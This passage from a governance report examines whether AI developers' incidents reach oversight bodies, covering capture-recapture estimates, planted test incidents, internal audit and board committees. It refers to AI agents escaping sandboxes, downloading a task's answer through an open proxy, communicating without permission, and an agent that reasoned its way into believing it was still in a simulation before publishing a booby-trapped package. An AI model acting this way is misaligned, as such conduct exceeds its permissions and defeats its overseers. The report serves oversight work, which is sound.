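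*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Rearranging gives

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

This simple estimate tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer if there is no overlap at all. A version by the statistician Douglas Chapman reduces the first problem and avoids the second:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1 = (41 × 31) / 13 − 1 ≈ 97

About 57 incidents were therefore never escalated. The second team found 18 of them, and about 39 are still unknown. By this estimate, the oversight body heard of 41% of the reportable incidents.

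The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of just 12 incidents. Its variance is approximately

(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)(*n*₁ − *m*)(*n*₂ − *m*) / ((*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2))

which here gives a standard error of about 16. The 95% interval for the total runs from roughly 65 to 129, so the number never escalated could be anywhere from 25 to 89. An oversight body could reasonably conclude that it is missing a large share of incidents, but it should not quote 57 as if someone had counted them.

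The estimate is also compatible with the same quarter's sample of 299 closed alerts, which contained no omissions. Even if all 57 omissions were among the 11,400 alerts that staff closed without a ticket, a random sample of 299 would include none of them about 22% of the time.

### When both sources notice the same incidents

The formula assumes that incidents appear in the two sources independently. In practice, both sources are likely to include an agent that crashes a server and to omit one that quietly leaves a file where it should not. This makes the overlap larger than it would be by chance, so the estimate is too low.

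Suppose there were really 200 reportable incidents in the quarter, of which 40 were conspicuous and 160 were quiet:

| | Actual number | Escalated | Found by second team | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 40 | 30 | 15 | 11 |
| Quiet | 160 | 10 | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

Within each group, the two sources overlap about as much as chance would produce, so they are independent. But the totals are the same as before, so the formula still gives 97, which is less than half the true number. The second team can't detect the error from the totals.

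If reviewers can tell the two kinds of incident apart, they can estimate each separately. Chapman's formula then gives about 40 conspicuous incidents and 87 quiet ones, or 127 in all. This is closer to the truth but still much too low, because a single match among the quiet incidents is too few for a reliable estimate.

The hospital figures suggest that this problem would be serious at an AI developer. Staff reported every injury from a fall but no cases of fluid overload, so a second source with the same habits would have given a reassuring estimate based mostly on falls. The second team should therefore work from different evidence. If staff rely on alerts about network traffic, the team could read the agents' messages or start from complaints by outside organisations.

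Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If the second team describes an escalated incident differently and doesn't recognise the match, *m* falls. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 97 to 126. The team might also count events that were not reportable. If five of its 18 apparent omissions turned out to be harmless events, removing them would lower the estimate from 97 to 81. People who know both sets of records should check the matches and the disputed cases before anyone calculates the estimate. Both sources must also cover the same three months and use the same reporting rule.

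Neither source can find an incident in a run that left no logs, so the estimate stays the same however many such incidents there are. Conspicuous incidents are also especially likely to turn up in both sources, which lowers the estimate. An oversight body should therefore usually treat even a carefully checked estimate as a minimum.

Additional sources help even without a formula. Wei and Heim cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that had come from elsewhere. A bird hitting an aircraft is usually fairly easy to notice, so AI developers should not expect to reach 91% just by opening more channels.

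### Planting fake incidents

A planted test incident is a harmless simulated incident that a tester inserts to see whether staff notice and escalate it. The tester knows how many incidents she planted, so she doesn't need to estimate a total to calculate the share that reached the oversight body.

Airports test baggage screeners every day with threat image projection, software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the machine shows that the picture was fake and removes it so that the screener can check the bag again. The machine also alerts screeners when they miss a fake. Managers can see how each screener performs over many bags, although governments usually keep the detection rates secret.

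Frequent fakes also help screeners stay alert. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The volunteers were not professional screeners, but the result suggests that people search less well when they almost never find anything. A screener's detection rate may therefore be higher during a period of frequent tests than it would be without them.

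Undercover tests, in which agents try to carry forbidden items through a checkpoint, test much more of the system than fake images, which test only the person looking at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that American undercover teams had got mock explosives or banned weapons past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. In one case an agent set off an alarm, but the officer who searched him missed the fake bomb taped to his back. The equipment had detected something, as OpenAI's monitor did on 27 June, but the human check that followed failed.

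Suppose a tester plants 20 incidents in the hypothetical quarter by inserting convincing fake alerts into the on-call staff's queue, and 18 reach the oversight body. The estimated arrival rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%.

The body hears of only 41% of real incidents, according to the capture-recapture estimate. Even if there were only 65 incidents in all, the low end of the interval, the rate would be about 62%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the planted-incident test. Both results can be right because they measure different things. The tester wrote her 20 incidents to match the reporting rule and made sure each one raised an alert, whereas many real incidents are ambiguous and some never raise an alert. If 46% of real incidents produced alerts as clear as the planted incidents did, and staff escalated 90% of them, the body would hear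 of about 41%.

Together, the two results would suggest that most of the losses happen before an engineer sees a clear alert, so the company should improve its monitoring and its definitions before it retrains on-call staff. The results could also mean that staff recognised the tests and handled them with unusual care. The tester can investigate this by asking staff afterwards which alerts they had suspected were tests, and by comparing how quickly they dealt with the planted alerts and similar real ones.

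The place where the test enters determines how much of the route it examines:

| What the tester plants | What has to work for it to arrive | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless agent run that breaks a limit inside a sealed environment | Logging, monitors, the AI filter, triage and escalation | Incidents unlike the one planted |
| A simulated transcript | Monitors, the AI filter, triage and escalation | Whether the company logs real runs |
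| A simulated alert | Triage and escalation | Whether monitors notice anything |
| A simulated ticket | Escalation by managers | Whether an engineer would have opened a ticket |

Starting with an agent run gives the most information but requires the most care. Anthropic wrongly believed that its hacking tests were isolated from the internet. A tester who asked an agent to break a limit in an environment with the same fault could cause a real incident.

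### Who should know about a test

The on-call staff and their managers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. The same applies to any executive who has to forward the report, because an executive who knows that the oversight body is expecting it has a reason to send it on.

Somebody with authority to intervene has to know about the test, perhaps one senior security engineer who is not on the escalation route being tested. She can stop the test if staff are about to shut down an important service, call another company or send a false report to a regulator. If a real attack begins on the same day, she can also confirm that it is not part of the test.

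Before each test, the tester should write a description of it and send the oversight body a hash of that description, which the body can check against the full text afterward. This prevents the company from quietly dropping a test it failed, and prevents anyone from excusing a real omission by claiming that the incident was only a test.

A high arrival rate can simply mean that staff escalate everything, so the tester should also plant harmless decoys, such as an agent that makes an unusual but permitted connection. If staff escalated 18 of 20 planted incidents and 2 of 20 decoys, they could tell incidents from decoys fairly well. If they escalated 18 of the decoys too, the 90% arrival rate would not be evidence that they could recognize an incident.

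Tests also take up time. Twenty planted alerts among 12,000 add little to the queue, but each one could wake an engineer at night or stop work for several hours. Engineers who often lose sleep to tests may start to resent real alerts too.

When a company runs frequent tests, the greater danger is that an engineer dismisses a real incident as a test. American authorities had the opposite worry after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They switched off the fake images at airports because, according to the US Government Accountability Office, they feared delays and panic if screeners mistook the images for real threats.

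Claude made a similar mistake in the incidents Anthropic disclosed. Claude Mythos 5's instructions had told it that everything around it was simulated. Before publishing the booby-trapped package, it reasoned that doing so on the real internet would be a real attack. It then interpreted the evidence to fit its instructions and convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers' calendars showed the year 2026. An engineer who handles a planted alert every few days could similarly mistake a real alert for a planted one, especially when it comes from a hacking test, where strange behaviour is normal.

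The airport system reduces this risk by revealing that a threat is fake only after the screener has reported it. A developer can do the same. Staff would have to contain and escalate every alert as if it were real, and they would learn that it was a test only after the oversight body confirmed that it had received the report. An engineer who closed an alert because she thought it was a test would break the rule even if she was right.

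## What should internal audit check, and how independent can it be?

Someone has to trace the alerts, search the old transcripts and plant the test incidents. That person will struggle to do it honestly if they work for the people whose decisions they are checking. Large companies usually give this work to internal audit, a unit of employees that checks other units and reports to the board. Gomez and colleagues date the profession to the 1930s and describe it as standard at listed companies, financial firms and public bodies.

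Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, warns that people also use "internal audit" for any audit by a company's own staff. An engineer who rechecks a colleague's safety test is doing an internal audit in that loose sense, but both may answer to the same research director. A unit that answers to the board can report that the director was wrong without asking the director first.

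### The three lines model

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's global association, divides the work of managing risk among three "lines". Most listed companies use this model, according to Schuett, and it is particularly popular in finance. It would fit an AI developer roughly as follows:

| Line | Who this is at an AI developer | What they do when an agent escapes its sandbox |
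|---|---|---|
| First: teams whose work creates the risk and who must manage it | Research and engineering teams, including those that run hacking tests | Stop the run, record what happened and report it |
| Second: units that support, monitor and challenge those teams | The safety group and the staff who set monitoring rules | Decide whether the reporting rule covers the escape, and pass it up |
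| Third: internal audit | An audit unit that reports to the board | Check afterwards whether the other two did their part |

In practice, roles may be less clearly divided. Safety staff may build the monitors, set their thresholds and also judge the alerts. A safety engineer who closes an alert is making an operating decision, so someone outside the safety group has to check such decisions and audit the group's escalations, however cautious its members are.

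The model has critics, but its reason for a separate audit unit is hard to dispute. Non-executive directors work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett describes a chief risk officer who tells the board how much risk the company is running and a chief auditor who separately tells it how far to trust that account. In the invented quarter, the head of safety might tell the committee about 40 incidents, and the chief auditor might add that her staff had found another 18.

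### What makes an auditor independent

The chief auditor reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. Drawing on the IIA's standards and the Basel Committee's principles for banks, Gomez and colleagues add that auditors should be separate from the product and safety teams and have no incentives tied to building or releasing models. The IIA also expects auditors to have unrestricted access to the records, systems and people they need. The board approves the audit plan, so an executive who wants to keep a subject out of it has to persuade the directors.

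A reporting line gives little protection if the chief executive can choose the chief auditor, set her bonus or dismiss her. The board should make those decisions, or at least be able to veto them. If auditors at an AI developer own shares in the company, a finding that delays a release could cost them money, so the company might have to pay them entirely in cash.

People who move from a safety team into audit know the systems well, but they may judge controls they helped design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period to prevent this.

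### Schuett's argument and its limits

Schuett argues that the researchers who test a model often also want to release it, and may play down a worrying result without meaning to. When he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all promised to pause development if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the people involved had strong reasons to decide that the safeguards were good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether a company was keeping its promises or only following the formal steps.

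Internal audit could also give the board better information. Schuett mentions the OpenAI directors who dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in 2023 and reportedly felt that he had withheld information from them. He does not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

He also suggests that employees could take their concerns to the auditors, who do not answer to management. Sensitive information would then stay inside the company. He acknowledges that auditors do not typically do this. The OpenAI employee who reportedly told a director in a hallway about the India test could have gone to an audit unit instead.

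Schuett concedes three limits:

- **Friction.** Auditors take up the time of busy researchers, and a serious finding could delay a release by weeks or months. He thinks such a delay might be in the company's own interest.
- **Capture.** Executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper.
- **Skill.** Few people know both AI and auditing, so he recommends hiring some auditors and training them in AI, and training some AI governance specialists in auditing.

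The shortage of skilled people probably matters less when auditing escalation than when auditing other subjects. An auditor needs much less expertise to see that a serious alert has no matching entry in the escalation register than to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is valid. She may still need help to understand the alert.

The evidence that internal audit helps is indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate it with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but they come from other industries, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors.

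### Staffing, scope, access and frequency

Gomez and colleagues compare ways of setting up an audit unit at an AI developer, but they did not test any of them at a company.

Gomez and colleagues divide what auditors might examine into three levels. A model-level audit checks whether a model is as safe as its developer's tests suggest. A system-level audit covers the tools and processes around the model, such as logging, monitoring and incident response. A governance-level audit covers who makes decisions and how problems reach the board. Escalation depends on both the system and its governance, so an auditor has to examine them together. An audit of governance alone can miss technical problems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but had not patched a known flaw, which attackers then used.

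A developer can staff internal audit with its own employees, an outside firm or both. Employees know the systems and can read sensitive records without sending them outside the company, but outsiders may accuse the company of judging its own work. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to its secrets. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists. A company can change its arrangement as it grows. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audit in 2018, later used a mixed team and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

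An auditor's conclusions depend largely on what information she can access. Gomez and colleagues class incident records as "operational information", along with interviews and walkthroughs, in which staff take an auditor through a process step by step. Incident records are sensitive because they can reveal how staff bypass or reinterpret controls under pressure, which is also why an auditor needs them. Without them, she can confirm that a company has a sensible escalation procedure but not that anyone follows it. If the company withholds them, she should offer only "limited assurance", a weaker conclusion than auditors normally give, and explain what she could not examine.

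Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major AI model releases at about 110 days, so an annual audit could be three releases out of date by the time of the next audit. Auditing more often means more interviews and document requests for safety teams that are already busy, so Gomez and colleagues suggest adding audits mainly after serious incidents or for the riskiest areas. A rapid review of a single problem takes six to eight weeks and gives limited assurance. Software can also test some controls continuously, but it is expensive to build and someone has to check it.

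A developer could combine three checks on escalation. Software would compare alerts with the escalation register every night, auditors would examine the whole process once a year, and a serious incident would trigger a rapid review.

### How an auditor would examine escalation

No AI developer appears to have published an audit of this kind, so the procedure here adapts ordinary audit practice.

The auditor first needs **criteria**, the rules she will judge staff's actions against. The criteria must specify which incidents staff have to report, to whom and how quickly. If the policy only requires staff to escalate "as appropriate", her first finding is that it is too vague. She should agree the criteria with the oversight body before looking at any records. Otherwise a manager can argue later that an awkward incident was never supposed to count.

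She then asks for access to the alert log, the tickets and their edit histories, the on-call messages and the escalation register. She should get the oversight body's papers directly from its secretary, because those copies show what arrived, while the register lists only what staff recorded sending. With these records she can trace alerts and tickets forward to see whether they reached the body.

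The auditor should interview on-call staff one at a time, without their managers. She should show each engineer a real alert and ask what was on their screen at the time, what else was in the queue, whom they told, and what happened the last time they woke a manager at night. Engineers who are asked only whether they follow the procedure are likely to say yes. If several engineers separately mention that managers complain about such calls, which no log would show, the auditor can then look for messages that support or contradict this.

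**Decisions to close or downgrade** an incident deserve special attention because one person can remove an incident from the committee's view by changing its severity rating. Suppose that, of the 560 tickets staff did not escalate in the hypothetical quarter, 30 had at some point been rated high enough to go to the committee. The auditor reads all 30 and notes who lowered each rating, what new evidence that person had, and whether they were also responsible for keeping the test on schedule. She decides that 21 of the changes were justified. If test managers made seven of the other nine, the company needs to fix a conflict of interest in addition to reporting the nine incidents.

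Auditors **grade their findings** so that directors know which to read first. Gomez and colleagues give an invented example graded "medium", in which a company deleted data under its normal retention rules before investigators could use it. Their format includes the likely impact, a recommendation, management's response and a named owner. A similar format would suit the coding agent that used an open proxy to download the answer to its task:

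| Part of the finding | What the auditor might write |
|---|---|
| Grade | High |
| Finding | An agent escaped its sandbox and downloaded a file. Staff recorded only a misconfigured proxy, and the committee read only of "minor containment issues" |
| Cause | The ticket form asks which system failed but not what the agent did |
| Recommendation | Report the escape to the committee now, add a question about the agent to the form, and recheck the quarter's other proxy tickets |
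| Management's answer | We accept the finding but consider the grade too high, because the agent did no damage |
| Auditor's reply | The grade stands, because the policy requires a report of every escape |
| Owner and deadline | Head of infrastructure, 30 days |

Managers should see the draft report and point out factual errors, which the auditor should correct, but they should not be able to rewrite a finding or change its grade. If they disagree with a finding, their response should appear beside it so that the directors can read both. The auditor should keep every draft, record who asked for each change, and send the final version to the committee and the executives at the same time. The report should also list anything the auditor planned to examine but did not.

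After the deadline, the auditor checks for herself whether the owner has made the change. If she finds an ongoing incident, she should tell the committee the same day instead of saving it for the report.

### What auditors could have found in May and June 2026

An audit unit with these powers might have found the warnings at OpenAI before agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Much would have depended on the kind of audit:

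| Kind of audit | What auditors could plausibly have found | When |
|---|---|---|
| Planned audit of escalation from research tests, finished by the end of March | No clear rule on agents that communicate without permission; little monitoring of agents' reasoning in research workloads | More than three months before the break-in |
| Rapid review, begun on 1 June after a team saw the message board | The message board, the forbidden internet access, and who knew about them | Final report between 13 and 27 July, too late |
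| Nightly comparison of alerts with the escalation register | The alert of 27 June, with no matching entry | By Monday 29 June, 12 days before the break-in |
| Audit of the second quarter, begun on 1 July and lasting six weeks | Probably all of these | 12 August, a month after the break-in |

The rapid review could still have helped if the auditors had told the incident leaders about the message board as soon as they understood it, perhaps in mid-June. But someone would first have had to tell the auditors what the team had seen, and it is not clear that the team told anyone.

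The nightly comparison looks better, but it could easily have produced too many results to be useful. In the invented quarter, staff handled about 130 alerts a day and escalated fewer than one incident every two days, so almost every alert would have lacked a matching entry. The software would have had to pick out alerts where responders had recorded that an agent broke a limit. Those would have included the responders' finding of 27 June, and an auditor who read it on the Monday could have asked why the incident leaders had not heard about it.

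The planned audit is the most promising because an auditor can notice a missing rule before anything goes wrong. The auditor would still have had to choose to examine research tests, and executives would have had to act on her report. OpenAI was concentrating its own monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding, and an auditor who relied on the company's view of where the risks were could have focused there too.

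### The failure of internal audit at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo had all three lines, and its chief auditor, David Julian, reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. Thousands of its employees still opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, under pressure to meet sales goals.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought a case against Julian and against Paul McLinko, who directed audits of the branch network. After a 38-day hearing, the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) held that both had recklessly failed to plan adequate audits and to escalate what they knew.

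They had known about the problem since 2013. In January of that year, a member of McLinko's team told him that the bank's head of investigations considered it his biggest concern. In November, McLinko received a notice about 177 bankers suspected of faking deposits into accounts, which had already led to 30 dismissals. He admitted that he had not read the whole notice or shared it with Julian.

According to the OCC, the auditors planned only one audit from 2014 to 2016 that would have directly covered the misconduct in the bank's more than 6,000 branches. In October 2015, McLinko approved removing sales practices from that audit. The audit committee had read in July that the audit would focus on "account-opening and sales practices", and it received the same wording in November and again in February 2016. Julian testified that he learned of the change only in March. Later reports to the committee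 mentioned account opening but not sales practices, and did not explain that the plan had changed.

In May 2015, Julian told the board's risk committee that audits had found nothing systemic. That October, his unit privately concluded that the bank's management of sales practices needed improvement, but the OCC found that he did not tell the board. He first reported a "weak" rating in May 2017, after the bank had abolished the sales goals.

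Julian and McLinko argued that the directors already knew about the misconduct and that telling them again would bury more useful information. The Comptroller, who heads the OCC, answered that a serious risk that had gone unaddressed for nearly four years needed repeating. OpenAI gave a reason similar to Julian and McLinko's for not telling the public about the wiki that its agents took over.

McLinko also lost his independence from the managers he audited. He wanted them to see his team as "more of a partner" than an auditor. He promised two of their executives that the committee's reports would contain no surprises. Changes that one of these executives made to a draft audit report went into the final version.

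These findings warrant some caution because the OCC brought the case and its head decided it. Julian agreed under oath in 2018 that a competent auditor with his knowledge would have tested the controls against unauthorised accounts. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he attributed his statements that year to hindsight. But hindsight does not explain why the committee papers still contained promises of a sales practices examination that McLinko had already dropped.

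The Comptroller imposed penalties of $7 million on Julian and $1.5 million on McLinko in January 2025, and both men appealed. The OCC (2025) announced a settlement on 25 April that reduced the penalties to $100,000 and $50,000 and included personal cease-and-desist orders. The settlement ended the appeal, so the appeals court did not rule on the findings. In its announcement, the OCC did not explain the reductions or say whether the findings still stood.

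If the findings are right, the auditors did more harm than if they had only missed the problem. A bank examiner testified that Julian's presentation in May 2015 gave the directors the false impression that they did not need to do anything more. Without his reassurance, they might have asked more questions.

The same thing could happen at an AI developer if its auditors left research tests out of an escalation audit while the committee believed the audit covered them. The chief auditor should therefore need the committee's approval to narrow an audit. The Wells Fargo case also suggests that a board cannot rely on the reporting line alone, because Julian already had the direct access to directors that Schuett wants for auditors at AI companies.

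### What AI developers have disclosed

In a text last revised in 2024, Schuett wrote that none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function. He relied on public information and acknowledged that a company might have one under another name. This may also have changed since then. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that independent checks at AI developers covered company-wide governance or the developers' compliance with their own safety frameworks.

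OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises executives, which is a safety unit's job. OpenAI and Anthropic publish security certifications, but these do not show whether staff escalate AI incidents.

Anthropic has a stress-testing team whose job is to show how the company's safety methods could fail. In 2025 an internal stress-testing team reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and METR reviewed it from outside. Schuett mentions the team's work as an example of technical work that auditors might do, but does not count the team as an internal audit function.

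Google DeepMind has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which Schuett describes as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethics principles. Meta and DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies, where internal audit is standard, so they probably have auditors for finance and other ordinary business. It is not publicly known whether those auditors ever examine AI incidents, and even less is known about xAI.

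The European Code of Practice may force some of these companies to be more specific. Its eighth commitment requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. According to Gomez and colleagues, the code leaves each company to decide whether internal audit should do this. Each signatory should therefore be able to tell its directors who has the job and whether that person may read closed alerts.

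## What can a board committee with outside members do to check what it is told?

Directors usually learn about incidents from a briefing, in which managers choose what to describe. They learn more if they can also obtain the alerts, tickets and logs and have someone independent read them. Even committees that can stop a model's release often have no right to information beyond a briefing.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

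OpenAI (2024) announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. The members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman left the committee later that year. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), published in September, named four outside directors as members: Zico Kolter, the chair, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee also gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

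Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments and monitoring after release, and it meets representatives of the safety and security teams. In each case, employees decide what to present. Reports on monitoring after release would probably not have covered the warnings in May and June 2026, which came from internal tests and research.

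In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and the committee. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests, and led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. He can probably interpret an agent's transcript better than most directors, although he once managed some of the work he now oversees.

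Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the world should judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify. Outsiders can verify little about OpenAI's safety committee. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most important roles* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter, who leads the committee, said its proceedings were confidential and declined to say whether it had ever halted a release.

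### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation now controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a business that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for commitments about how the Foundation would oversee the company.

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the committee at the Foundation and gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*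 (2025), the committee oversees how OpenAI develops models as well as how it deploys them, so its remit seems to include hacking tests on unreleased models.

The memorandum grants weaker rights to information. Kolter does not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He receives everything the board regularly receives, plus anything else it gets about the safety and security of AI. If executives leave an incident out of the board's papers, it will also be missing from Kolter's copy.

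The memorandum does not give the committee an explicit right to alert logs, closed tickets or transcripts. However, the company must provide, free of charge, the employees, tools and operational support the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. The committee could therefore ask that board to demand an engineer to search the alert log for the committee.

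How well this would work depends on the directors. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by two advocacy groups that criticised the restructuring, found that everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Christiano has since joined the Foundation's board and is only a non-voting observer on the company's, so there are now at least two exceptions. The others would have to side with the Foundation against a company they also direct.

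Delaware law may offer another way to check, because it lets a director inspect a corporation's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to the position. Committee members who also sit on the company's board could use this right, although the company might dispute whether raw logs count as books and records. Kolter and Christiano are not directors of the company, which makes them more independent of it, but they may have a weaker claim to its files and so depend more on what it tells them. The contract between the Foundation and the company could fix this by naming the records that any committee member may see.

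### Why releases are easier to oversee than incidents

The committee has used its power over releases. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026, Kolter testified that it had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also asked many times for more information or data before its final review, which delayed releases too, and that nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain.

This is good evidence that the members do more than approve what they receive, but it covers only cases where the company comes to them. OpenAI needs the committee's review to release a model, so the committee will normally notice if no review takes place. But no similar step requires an incident report. If staff had told the committee nothing about the message board in May, the hacking tests would have continued as they did.

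OpenAI (2026) said in its 21 July announcement of the Hugging Face incident that the committee was overseeing its review, so the members presumably knew about the attack by then. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose how it kept the committee informed of the earlier failures and what the committee did about them.

The committee could use its control over releases to get information about incidents. Before it reviews a model, it could require a complete list of the times that model or a closely related one had broken a security limit. An executive who wanted to release the model on time would then have a reason to produce the list, and would take a large personal risk by leaving something out.

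### Anthropic's trust and the arrangements elsewhere

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 and designed it to eventually choose a majority of the company's directors. The trustees hold no financial stake in the company. Choosing directors is the trust's main power, and it does not run a safety committee that approves each release.

The trustees receive some safety information. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, executives who decided to deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards had to share their decision and the supporting assessment with the board and the trust. Employees could report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, and could take complaints about the officer to a director. The officer had to update the board on substantial breaches and general trends, but the published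 policy did not require the same updates for the trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

These were also rights to be briefed. The officer decides which breaches are "substantial" enough to include in the summary, and Anthropic has not described any right for trustees to obtain the underlying reports or logs. The trustees could respond to poor information by choosing different directors, but only if they knew it was poor.

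Google DeepMind relies on internal councils, including its Responsibility and Safety Council. Their members are employees, who may get information more easily than outsiders. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier expect this of internal boards in general, because the members know the organisation and have contacts in it. They also warn that such members have less protection if they oppose management, which can disband an internal board.

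Meta has an Oversight Board with outside members, but its binding decisions cover content on Facebook and Instagram, not escaped agents. The boards of Meta and Alphabet, DeepMind's parent, each have a committee of outside directors that oversees risk. xAI has not announced any comparable safety body.

| Company | Body closest to the role | Outside members | What it hears in briefings | Published right to raw incident records |
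|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Yes | Safety evaluations, monitoring after release, and what the company's board receives | None explicit; the Foundation can demand staff and tools |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Under the 2025 policy, assessments behind some deployment decisions | None |
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils; Alphabet's audit committee | Only on Alphabet's committee | Internal safety reviews; general risk reports to the directors | None specific to AI incidents |
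| Meta | The board's audit and risk committee | Yes | General risk reports | None specific to AI incidents |
| xAI | None announced | – | – | – |

### What Delaware courts expect of directors

Many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts have largely defined what directors must do to stay informed.

The leading case concerns Caremark, a health-care company that paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The directors knew about the company's contracts with doctors, and advisers had assured them that these were lawful. They apparently did not hear about the payments that broke the law. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for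 informing them. Until then, directors could argue that they didn't need to look for wrongdoing unless something had made them suspicious.

Delaware's Supreme Court adopted this duty in 2006. Directors breach it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and consciously ignore it.

***Marchand v. Barnhill*** (2019) arose after contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. Managers had received reports of listeria bacteria at the company's plants for years. The board minutes gave no sign that the directors had received these reports, although managers had given them some favourable news about food safety. The board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to raise the subject. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' case proceed because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream,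 and the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor it.

The shareholders relied on what was missing from the minutes. They had no document showing that the directors had decided to ignore listeria. A safety committee whose minutes never mention escaped agents could face the same argument.

In the **Boeing** case (2021), shareholders sued after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety, and the directors had no regular way to hear employees' safety complaints. Managers chose when to tell the board about safety, and much of the board's discussion was about production and cost. After the first crash, in October 2018, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. The second crash followed less than five months later. The court found the shareholders' case plausible, and the directors later settled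 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

**McDonald's** (2023) extended the duty to officers, the executives who run a company. Shareholders alleged that the global head of human resources, David Fairhurst, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and failed to report it upward. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that officers must watch for serious problems in their own areas and pass warnings to the chief executive or the board. Directors depend on officers to do this because they see little of the company themselves. The court later dismissed the claims against the directors, who had acted once they knew about the harassment. The case against Fairhurst then ended too, because the shareholders could no longer show they were entitled to sue on the company's behalf.

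The McDonald's ruling is relevant to a warning at OpenAI. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed top executives to say the company was not monitoring new models properly during tests, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. OpenAI's spokesman said the company took any security concerns seriously. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the board. If nobody did, a court might ask why the executives thought the directors did not need to know. It would still need evidence of bad faith, which is much harder to prove than a poor decision.

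### Why such lawsuits rarely succeed

Allen called the Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Courts dismiss most of these cases before shareholders can demand internal documents or question witnesses. Marchand and Boeing are famous partly because they were not dismissed at that stage.

Courts may tolerate poor reporting to a board. In a 2022 case over a cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds, shareholders alleged that the full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years, although it had made committees responsible for it. The court dismissed the claim. It considered the reporting poor, but found no bad faith and no allegation that the company had broken a law. An AI developer's directors could make the same defence if a committee heard about an escaped agent and did not tell the rest of the board.

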